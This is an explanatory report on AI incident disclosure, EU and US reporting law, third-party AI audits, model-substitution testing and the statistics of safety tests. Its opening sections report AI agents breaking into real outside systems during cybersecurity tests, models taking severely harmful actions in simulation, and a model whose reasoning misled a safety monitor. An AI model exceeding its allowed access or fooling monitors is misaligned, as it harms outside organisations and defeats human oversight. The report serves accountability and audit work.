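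The last stage is to test the correction. OpenAI calculated that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve a monitor for its review, so this result is weak evidence that the system would catch the next incident. In Anthropic's simulation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is an improvement, but Anthropic says doubts about the simulation make it hard to know how concerning the remaining 30% is. Testing also showed that one of Anthropic's new monitors failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

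### Who noticed, and how late

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. In all three cases, Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests, had an environment that was mistakenly open to the internet.

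The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that was preparing an independent investigation.

| Event in 2026 | Who noticed | How late | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Eight days for OpenAI's alert | Notice on 21 July, technical report on 26 August |
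| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, searching old records | About three months for the earliest | Report on 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters another outside system, January | Anthropic, gathering records for METR | About seven months | Account in September |
| Models exceed the limits of a UK AI Security Institute test, from 25 July | The institute's security monitoring | Three days after the test began | OpenAI's notice on 4 August |

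The institute did best on speed, stopping the tests and containing the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it (OpenAI, 2026). It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the detection. OpenAI's notice also covers a separate incident at Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

Meta's case became public through Jyoti Mann's article in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which cited people familiar with the matter. Meta then confirmed in a statement, carried by Shepparton News, that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta attributed the model's internet access to a mistake by Irregular and said it was investigating. The statement is much less informative than the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, which include timelines and the results of later tests.

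In September, outside researchers found about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a little-known German wiki. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident and said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that a disclosure standard would not help with messages that nobody had detected.

A developer that knows of an incident may still report it late or to the wrong place. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls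 OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the message went to a public inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays on the government's side too. A hospital that depends on outside suppliers could avoid part of this problem by giving each of them the number of a person who answers at night.

### What European law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their operational life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. Reporting depends on monitoring, since a provider that collects little information from deployers will learn of few incidents to report.

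The EU AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A hiring filter that unlawfully rejects older applicants could therefore qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. Companies have complained that many of the definition's terms are vague. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, and its examples of malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to the law firm Hunton. A drop in accuracy is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms in the definition.

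As adopted in 2024, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. For medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If a patient died after the scan-triage tool missed a bleed, the death would therefore come under the EU's separate rules on medical devices.

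The European Commission had planned for incident reporting to begin in August 2026. An amending regulation has since postponed the main obligations for standalone high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The date is now August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. It is less clear whether the postponement also applies to Article 73, which had its own start date of 2 August 2026, so a cautious provider would prepare to report now. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

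General-purpose models that pose systemic risk come under a different provision, Article 55. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

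### The rules in California, New York and Illinois

The three states regulate developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A hospital that only uses such a model does not have to report incidents under these laws. The deadlines below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

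| State | Law takes effect | Usual deadline | If there is an imminent risk to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois, they go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If an incident there poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable public safety authority within 24 hours. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which the other two states do not.

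The Illinois reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This is fair to a developer that has just discovered an old problem, but it also lets a developer that seldom reads its logs report incidents later. Under such a rule, a seven-month delay in finding an incident would not in itself be a breach.

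The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In Illinois, it covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

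The Hugging Face incident led to no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably meet this definition only under the deception category. OpenAI's agents got past its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents used deception to do so and whether catastrophic risk increased. The Medicare case seems even less likely to qualify. Illinois's law might therefore not have required a report on any of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, even if it had been in force.

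The public will learn little from the reports that developers file. From 2029, the Illinois agency must publish a yearly summary of anonymised and aggregated incident information. California is due to start publishing similar summaries in 2027. In the EU, Article 73 reports go to an authority, not to the public.

More detailed accounts still depend on voluntary disclosure by the companies. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on which misbehaviour it will disclose, together with six reports. It is also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies signed an accord with the White House in which they promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord creates no new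 regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) had called for federal disclosure obligations in August, but Congress had not enacted any by early December.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

An AI system with fewer incident reports can have a higher failure rate, because the number of reports also depends on how much the system is used and how often staff notice and report its failures. Suppose hospitals run one scan-triage tool on a million scans a year, and it fails dangerously on one scan in 10,000. They run a second tool on 100,000 scans a year, and it fails dangerously on one in 1,000. Each tool therefore fails 100 times a year. Staff notice half of the first tool's failures and report 40% of those, which makes 20 reports. They notice a fifth of the second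 tool's failures and report half of those, which makes ten reports, even though the second tool's failure rate is ten times higher.

A regulator cannot work out how common a problem is from incident reports alone. The US Food and Drug Administration warns users of its public database of medical-device reports about this limit. Its reasons include under-reporting, unverified claims and the lack of information on how often people use each device.

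Anthropic's search is unusual because it gives the number of runs searched as well as the number affected. It found six affected runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about four per 100,000. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The total was then seven affected runs, or about 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, including training and tests unrelated to cybersecurity, not because the models had become safer. Neither rate applies to ordinary customers, who do not tell Claude to attack computers and whose version has safeguards that these tests left out.

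The number of incidents also depends on how people group events. Anthropic counted four runs against one organisation as a single incident. The UK AI Security Institute listed 19 events from one evaluation, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Irregular's faulty test environments affected models from three developers, and one analyst could record this as several incidents while another recorded it as a single failure by a supplier.

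The public incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, sometimes splits one incident across several entries and sometimes groups several incidents in one. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) are separate entries for the same event, both dated 6 August. A third entry, OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026), combines that event with an unrelated court ruling. Four days later, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) grouped Meta's incident with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting all four entries would therefore count Meta's incident four times, while counting only the last would record one incident even though three companies were involved.

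Press attention affects when incidents are reported as well as how many. The testing incidents took place between January and July, but most became public between mid-July and early September, after Hugging Face and OpenAI came forward. A graph of disclosures would show a surge in late summer, much of it due to companies searching old logs and journalists asking questions. After the first two companies' disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that these showed the risk was real but did not establish an industry pattern.

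A single well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible, and the organisation can add it to the regression tests that every later version must pass. To estimate how often the failure happens, the organisation must also know how many runs or conversations it searched and how many failures its search would miss. An Illinois incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the agency also asked how much use the developer had searched, and by what method, its yearly summaries could include rates as well as counts.

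## How an independent audit is carried out

In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the result checks the claims an organisation makes about itself, such as those in a developer's incident report or a hospital's monitoring figures.

Suppose the hospital's insurer will cover the scan-triage tool only if an outsider checks the claim that it flagged 285 of 300 confirmed bleeds from January to June. Accountants have a general standard for checking claims other than past financial results, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2013). It is not specific to AI, and an accountant who audits the triage tool will need outside experts, probably a radiologist and a machine-learning engineer. IAASB (2026) has amended the standard as part of a project on the use of such experts, and the amendments apply to engagements that begin on or after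 15 December 2026.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed procedure for the companies that train the most capable models.

### Commission, criteria and scope

Under ISAE 3000, the engaging party hires the auditor, the responsible party is responsible for what the auditor examines, and the intended users rely on the report. When a hospital hires an auditor to examine its own AI tool for an insurer, the hospital is both the engaging party and the responsible party, and the insurer is the intended user. The hospital then pays the auditor examining it, which threatens the auditor's independence. Sometimes the law requires an audit, as Illinois law will for frontier developers from 2028.

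The hospital and the auditor next agree on what the auditor will examine. In an attestation engagement, the hospital has already counted the bleeds, and the auditor checks its statement of the results. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the counting, which usually takes more work but makes the result less dependent on the hospital's records.

The criteria here would include a definition of a confirmed bleed, a rule for which scans count and the 90% minimum. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit. Auditors can draw on laws, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments. Checking a company against its own policy is convenient, but the company can easily pass if that policy is weak. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and pass marks,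 and suggest that they register these before seeing any results.

The scope of an audit determines what the auditor leaves out. An auditor may examine a company's public chatbot and miss a riskier internal model with wider permissions, or test a model with one set of filters while users get another. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat can still contribute to harm when a program chains many of its answers. If thieves can copy the model's weights, they can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

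For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That scope suits a regulator or an investor, but the insurer has a narrower question. It would learn little about missed bleeds on one hospital's scanners from a favourable opinion on the developer as a whole.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor test

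| Access | What the auditor can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system responds to the auditor's own inputs | Abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal; other systems the company runs |
| Partial internals, such as token probabilities, or a version without safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed; signs that it is holding back in tests | Causes that only the weights or training data would reveal |
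| Full weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities; what the model's internal activity shows | Which version users get, and how the company handles it |
| Documents and staff interviews | Whether staff followed the release policy; past incidents; who decided what | How the system actually behaves |

An auditor who can only query the triage tool could run it on scans that the developer has never seen. If the developer also supplied the score behind each decision, the auditor could see whether the missed bleeds scored just below the alert threshold or the tool had rated them as harmless. Lowering the threshold might fix the near misses, while the confident errors would probably require a better model. Neither test would show that night staff had switched off the alerts, but the auditor might learn this from an interview.

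Companies worry that deep access will expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries use, such as isolated rooms, monitored laptops and small teams under strict confidentiality agreements. The test environment should also keep the company from watching the tests, because it could train its model on the questions. Auditors can plant distinctive text in their test material and check later models for traces of it.

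Some technical protections are still at an early stage. Working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, OpenMined has tried out software that protects both the model and the auditor's tests inside secure hardware, but only on small systems that were not in production.

If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise the company could improve its result by withholding its worst records.

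### Evidence from records and interviews

ISAE 3000 distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. Three hundred scans may be enough to estimate how many bleeds the tool finds, but if the hospital took them all during the day, they are poor evidence of how it performs at night. The standard also counts omissions as misstatements, so a hospital that left out the night scans without saying so would have made a false claim even if every figure was correct.

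To check the hospital's claim, the auditor could first search the scanners' logs for emergency scans missing from the hospital's list. Outside radiologists could reread a random sample, including scans originally reported as normal, to look for overlooked bleeds. The auditor would also compare the dates of software updates and scans to confirm that version 4.2 produced all 285 alerts.

The procedure that Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* relies heavily on interviews, which can explain how a system came to be built and whether anyone wanted it. They call the procedure assurance rather than an audit because it examines the development process as well as the results, takes place throughout the system's life and is meant to help the organisation improve.

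The assessor first identifies the leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people, and asks each group about its part in every stage from the original idea to monitoring. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documentation. Using a scoring table with four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", the assessor then grades the process and the outcome separately on each topic. For example, a team may study carefully how a tool would fit into an office's work and still build one that fits badly.

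The assessor gives the whole system one of four overall grades. The lowest means the assessor did not have enough access to judge. The other three, in ascending order, are failing to meet baseline expectations, meeting the baseline without evidence of best practice, and meeting best practice. Giving inadequate access its own grade is useful because readers cannot mistake a refusal of access for a pass.

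Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already decommissioned, and they interviewed four employees there. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people there.

The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would miss. A leader at the firm said the document tool began because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence that the project was technically feasible. A designer called it something "no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted concrete information on the tool's effects but had no way to get it. Both projects had also lost knowledge when staff left, and the housing model had been through three teams of developers.

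The trials are weak evidence that the procedure works as a whole. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance records or documentation of either system, so they tested the interviews but hardly tested the assessment of outcomes. From interviews alone, an auditor at the hospital could not tell whether the tool missed 5% of bleeds or 50%. They also used the first case to design the scoring table, then applied the table to that same case. No one from an affected community took part, and the trials did not compare the procedure with another method.

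Six outside experts also commented after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the procedure was comprehensive and usable, but one found it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some warned that assessors might judge the same evidence differently. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

### Safety cases and how to attack them

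A developer may give the auditor a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. The people who write a safety case often draw it as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. They are also supposed to assess their confidence in the argument and keep the safety case up to date throughout the system's life.

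For the triage tool, the main claim might be that both the tool and the radiologist on duty miss no more than one bleed in 500. The argument could be that the tool misses 5% of bleeds and that radiologists, who read every scan, miss 2%. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%, or one in 1,000, which is half the limit.

The auditor should check whether the two kinds of error are independent, because the multiplication is valid only if they are. Faint bleeds are hard for both software and people to see. If radiologists overlook 20% of the bleeds that the tool misses, 1% of all bleeds go undetected, which is five times the limit, even if both original figures are correct. The auditor should also ask when the hospital measured the radiologists' 2% miss rate. If it did so before buying the tool, radiologists may since have become less careful with scans that the tool does not flag.

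Engineers call an objection to a safety case a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a list of defeaters. One is that an AI might use strategies that no human would, so comparing it with human ability could understate the risk. Another concerns the main claim's target of one in 10,000. According to the list, nobody has derived this number or assessed the confidence in it, and the problem is rated moderate and unresolved.

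The worked case relies on the AI lacking certain abilities, and also on human oversight and other safeguards. Many of the objections would defeat the case if inability were its only defence, but it treats them as less serious because the safeguards remain. An auditor would have to check whether those safeguards would still work against a system that had the abilities. If not, both defences could fail together, as with the faint bleeds.

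A safety case helps an auditor because it shows the steps between a test result and a claim about safety. But the company makes the case and chooses which claims to defend, so the auditor has to look for dangers the case omits as well as gaps in its argument.

### Is it the same model?

An audit of a model is of little use to customers who get a different one. A hosting service might save money by running a compressed version or sending some requests to a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the text that comes back.

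Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to check this by comparing outputs. The auditor sends the same prompts, several times each, to a trusted copy of the model and to the service. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sources is then:

distance = average matches within the trusted answers + average matches within the service's answers − 2 × average matches between the two groups

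Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas for identical models it should be close to zero. To find out whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

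In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as compression or a hidden watermark, using about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per check. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's released weights. A provider can also cause such differences by compressing the model or setting it up incorrectly, so they do not prove fraud.

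Later work found stronger signs of substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer access to models such as GPT-5 without the developer's regional restrictions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of 24 reseller endpoints with the "fingerprints" of known models. Eleven failed the check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers say that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is running but not proof. They audited only three of the 17 resellers they identified, so the failure rate may not apply to the others and is even less likely to apply to official services.

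A service that substitutes another model for only one request in ten is harder to catch. Honest providers' answers also differ, because the providers choose different settings for randomness and repetition. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. The method uses the claimed model to score how unlikely each answer is. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score as very unlikely, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

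With 200 requests, Mei and colleagues had at least a 69% chance of detecting one-in-ten substitution in 13 of the 16 combinations they tested. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 ordinary, honest endpoints. That is tolerable for a single audit, but a weekly test at the worst endpoint would give three or four false alarms a year. In their comparison on short answers, adapted versions of older tests, including the one from 2024, never detected one-in-ten substitution.

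The method almost completely failed in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform and giving long answers. The chance of detection was never above 7%, even when the substitute handled a quarter of the requests. The method can also flag a provider for an innocent reason. One provider that openly added its own system prompt failed most of its checks.

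These comparisons need a trustworthy reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and *API-TAIL* both require a copy of the claimed model that the auditor can run, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. An auditor working inside the company can instead record a statistical signature of the model under examination and compare it with that of the public service. The auditor would sensibly query the service through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company cannot recognise the requests and send them to the examined model. The settings have to be the same in both tests, or the auditor may mistake a different system prompt for a different model.

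Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that secure hardware could be used to prove which model is running. This would be stronger evidence than comparing outputs, but providers would have to adopt the hardware and accept its effects on performance.

### The company's reply and the auditor's conclusion

Before the report is final, the company should be able to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to the draft findings. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document these responses, include them in the final record where appropriate, and send unresolved disagreements to arbitration or a similar process. For example, the hospital might show that three of the missed bleeds were duplicate records, in which case the auditor should correct the count. If the hospital objects that a 90% minimum is too strict, the auditor should keep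 it, because the hospital agreed to it before the count.

Companies may also fix problems before publication. This is good for patients, but if the report describes only the repaired system, readers can't tell how the hospital's own monitoring performed. The auditor can avoid this by reporting both the original fault and the repair.

ISAE 3000 allows two grades of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of approving a materially wrong statement to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion:

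*In our opinion, the hospital's statement that version 4.2 flagged 285 of 300 confirmed bleeds is correct in all material respects, measured against the agreed criteria.*

For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of error, although the result must still add meaningfully to the reader's confidence. The conclusion is negative in form:

*Based on the procedures we performed and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the hospital's statement is materially misstated.*

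The insurer should ask what procedures the auditor carried out. If the auditor only interviewed two managers and read a spreadsheet, there was little chance that anything would come to the auditor's attention.

Neither grade has a fixed percentage. The hospital's 95% lower bound accounts for chance variation among scans, while the grade of assurance reflects the risk that the auditor has approved a false statement. An auditor can therefore give reasonable assurance that a hospital has correctly reported a very uncertain result, or even a bad one. For measurable assurance, the insurer needs the figures and conditions in the hospital's statement as well as the auditor's opinion on them.

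If the auditor cannot obtain enough evidence for either grade of assurance, and stating a reservation would not be enough, the standard requires the auditor to decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, to withdraw from the audit.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a finer scale for frontier AI companies in January 2026. The cost figures in the table are their rough estimates, which they call very uncertain.

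| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, including written reasoning and token probabilities; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | About $300,000 to $600,000 |
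| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Partial internals, safety cases, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly several million dollars a year |
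| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor trusts most of what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model being examined is the one in use. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

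Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Early pilots had already reached AAL-1. The researchers expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet, but thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

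The names of the assurance levels can be confusing. AAL-1 is called "limited" assurance, a term also used in ISAE 3000, but Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. The "moderate" level has no counterpart among the accountants' two grades.

The scale is useful because it requires auditors to disclose what they could have missed. It ranks audits by access and effort, but does not measure how often an audit at each level reaches the wrong conclusion. Companies could help measure this by planting known faults in a test system and its records, then having separate teams audit it at AAL-1 and AAL-2. The difference in how many faults the teams found would show what a customer gains by paying more for an AAL-2 audit.

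### Publication, follow-up and expiry

The report should state the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. The insurer should check that the summary keeps the exclusions, because omitting the sentence about night scans will make the tool look safer than the auditor found it to be.

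At the next engagement, the auditor checks whether the organisation carried out the recommendations. If it did not, Kim and colleagues advise finding out what prevented this and revising the recommendations. The auditor must also check whether the report's conclusion still applies, because the system may have changed since then.

Such changes are common and often unannounced. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

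The researchers could not confirm the 37 changes they detected. Two of the providers they contacted did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Still, the detected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an average endpoint would have a 19% chance of changing within three months of an audit and a 58% chance within a year. The rate varied widely, from 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so a single expiry date for every audit would make little sense.

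Hourly tests of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 method. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned the necessary probabilities. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next one. A small change in the model can break the tie and so change the answers. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones.

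An alarm of this kind means that the auditor needs to look again, but it is not proof that the system has become less safe. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when a key assumption fails. They would reassess slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be before a finding lapses. Nobody could afford to keep an audit valid if every small update cancelled it, but a company that decided which updates mattered could keep an outdated report in use.

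The hospital and the auditor can agree in the contract which changes suspend the auditor's finding. Any change that invalidates the hospital's own claim would also suspend the finding until the auditor had rerun an agreed set of scans. Changing the colour of the alert would not suspend it unless radiologists began to overlook the alert.

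## What tests and monitoring records can prove

An auditor may confirm that a developer ran 3,000 tests and found no failures. The buyer still has to work out how often the system could fail in use, which is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the trials are independent and the system fails in a share p of them. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out is therefore the one at which

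(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when n is large the answer is very close to 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 clean trials do not rule out 10,000 failures a day. A single failure in the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

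*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing. It would still have a 12% chance of passing the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts.

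Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model.

### Similar test items count for less

The 3,000 trials may not be independent. A developer could write 100 templates, such as a question about returning a product, and fill in 30 product names for each. A model that handles one version of a question well will probably handle the other 29 well too.

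Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and r is the correlation between results from the same template. If r is 0, the results are unrelated, and if it is 1, all versions of a template pass or fail together. With 30 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 440 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.7%.

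That figure is a rough guide. Kaur warns that the design effect describes how much an estimate varies, so putting the reduced number into the zero-failure formula is only a shortcut. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between templates and gives a bound of about 0.33% for this example. If r were 1, only the 100 templates would count, and the bound would be 3%.

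A developer cannot estimate the correlation r from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary. The developer has to take r from similar tests that did produce failures, or assume a cautiously high value.

Correlation between answers to the same prompt can greatly reduce the information a test provides. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name individual people, used 2,400 answers, an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

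The reduction in effective sample size also depends on which statistic is being estimated. In an experiment on documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) found that the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A developer therefore cannot calculate one effective sample size and reuse it for every claim.

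Developers also need to specify what they count as a trial. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do this. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

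### Checking a live record again and again

The zero-failure formula assumes the team fixes the number of trials in advance, but a monitoring team looks at a growing record and may stop when it likes the result.

Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 500, twice the permitted rate of 0.1%. Any given run of 3,000 conversations has only a 0.25% chance of containing no failures. But if the team keeps monitoring until it sees 3,000 conversations in a row without a failure, it will need about 200,000 conversations on average, or ten to eleven weeks at a million conversations a year. The team could then falsely claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

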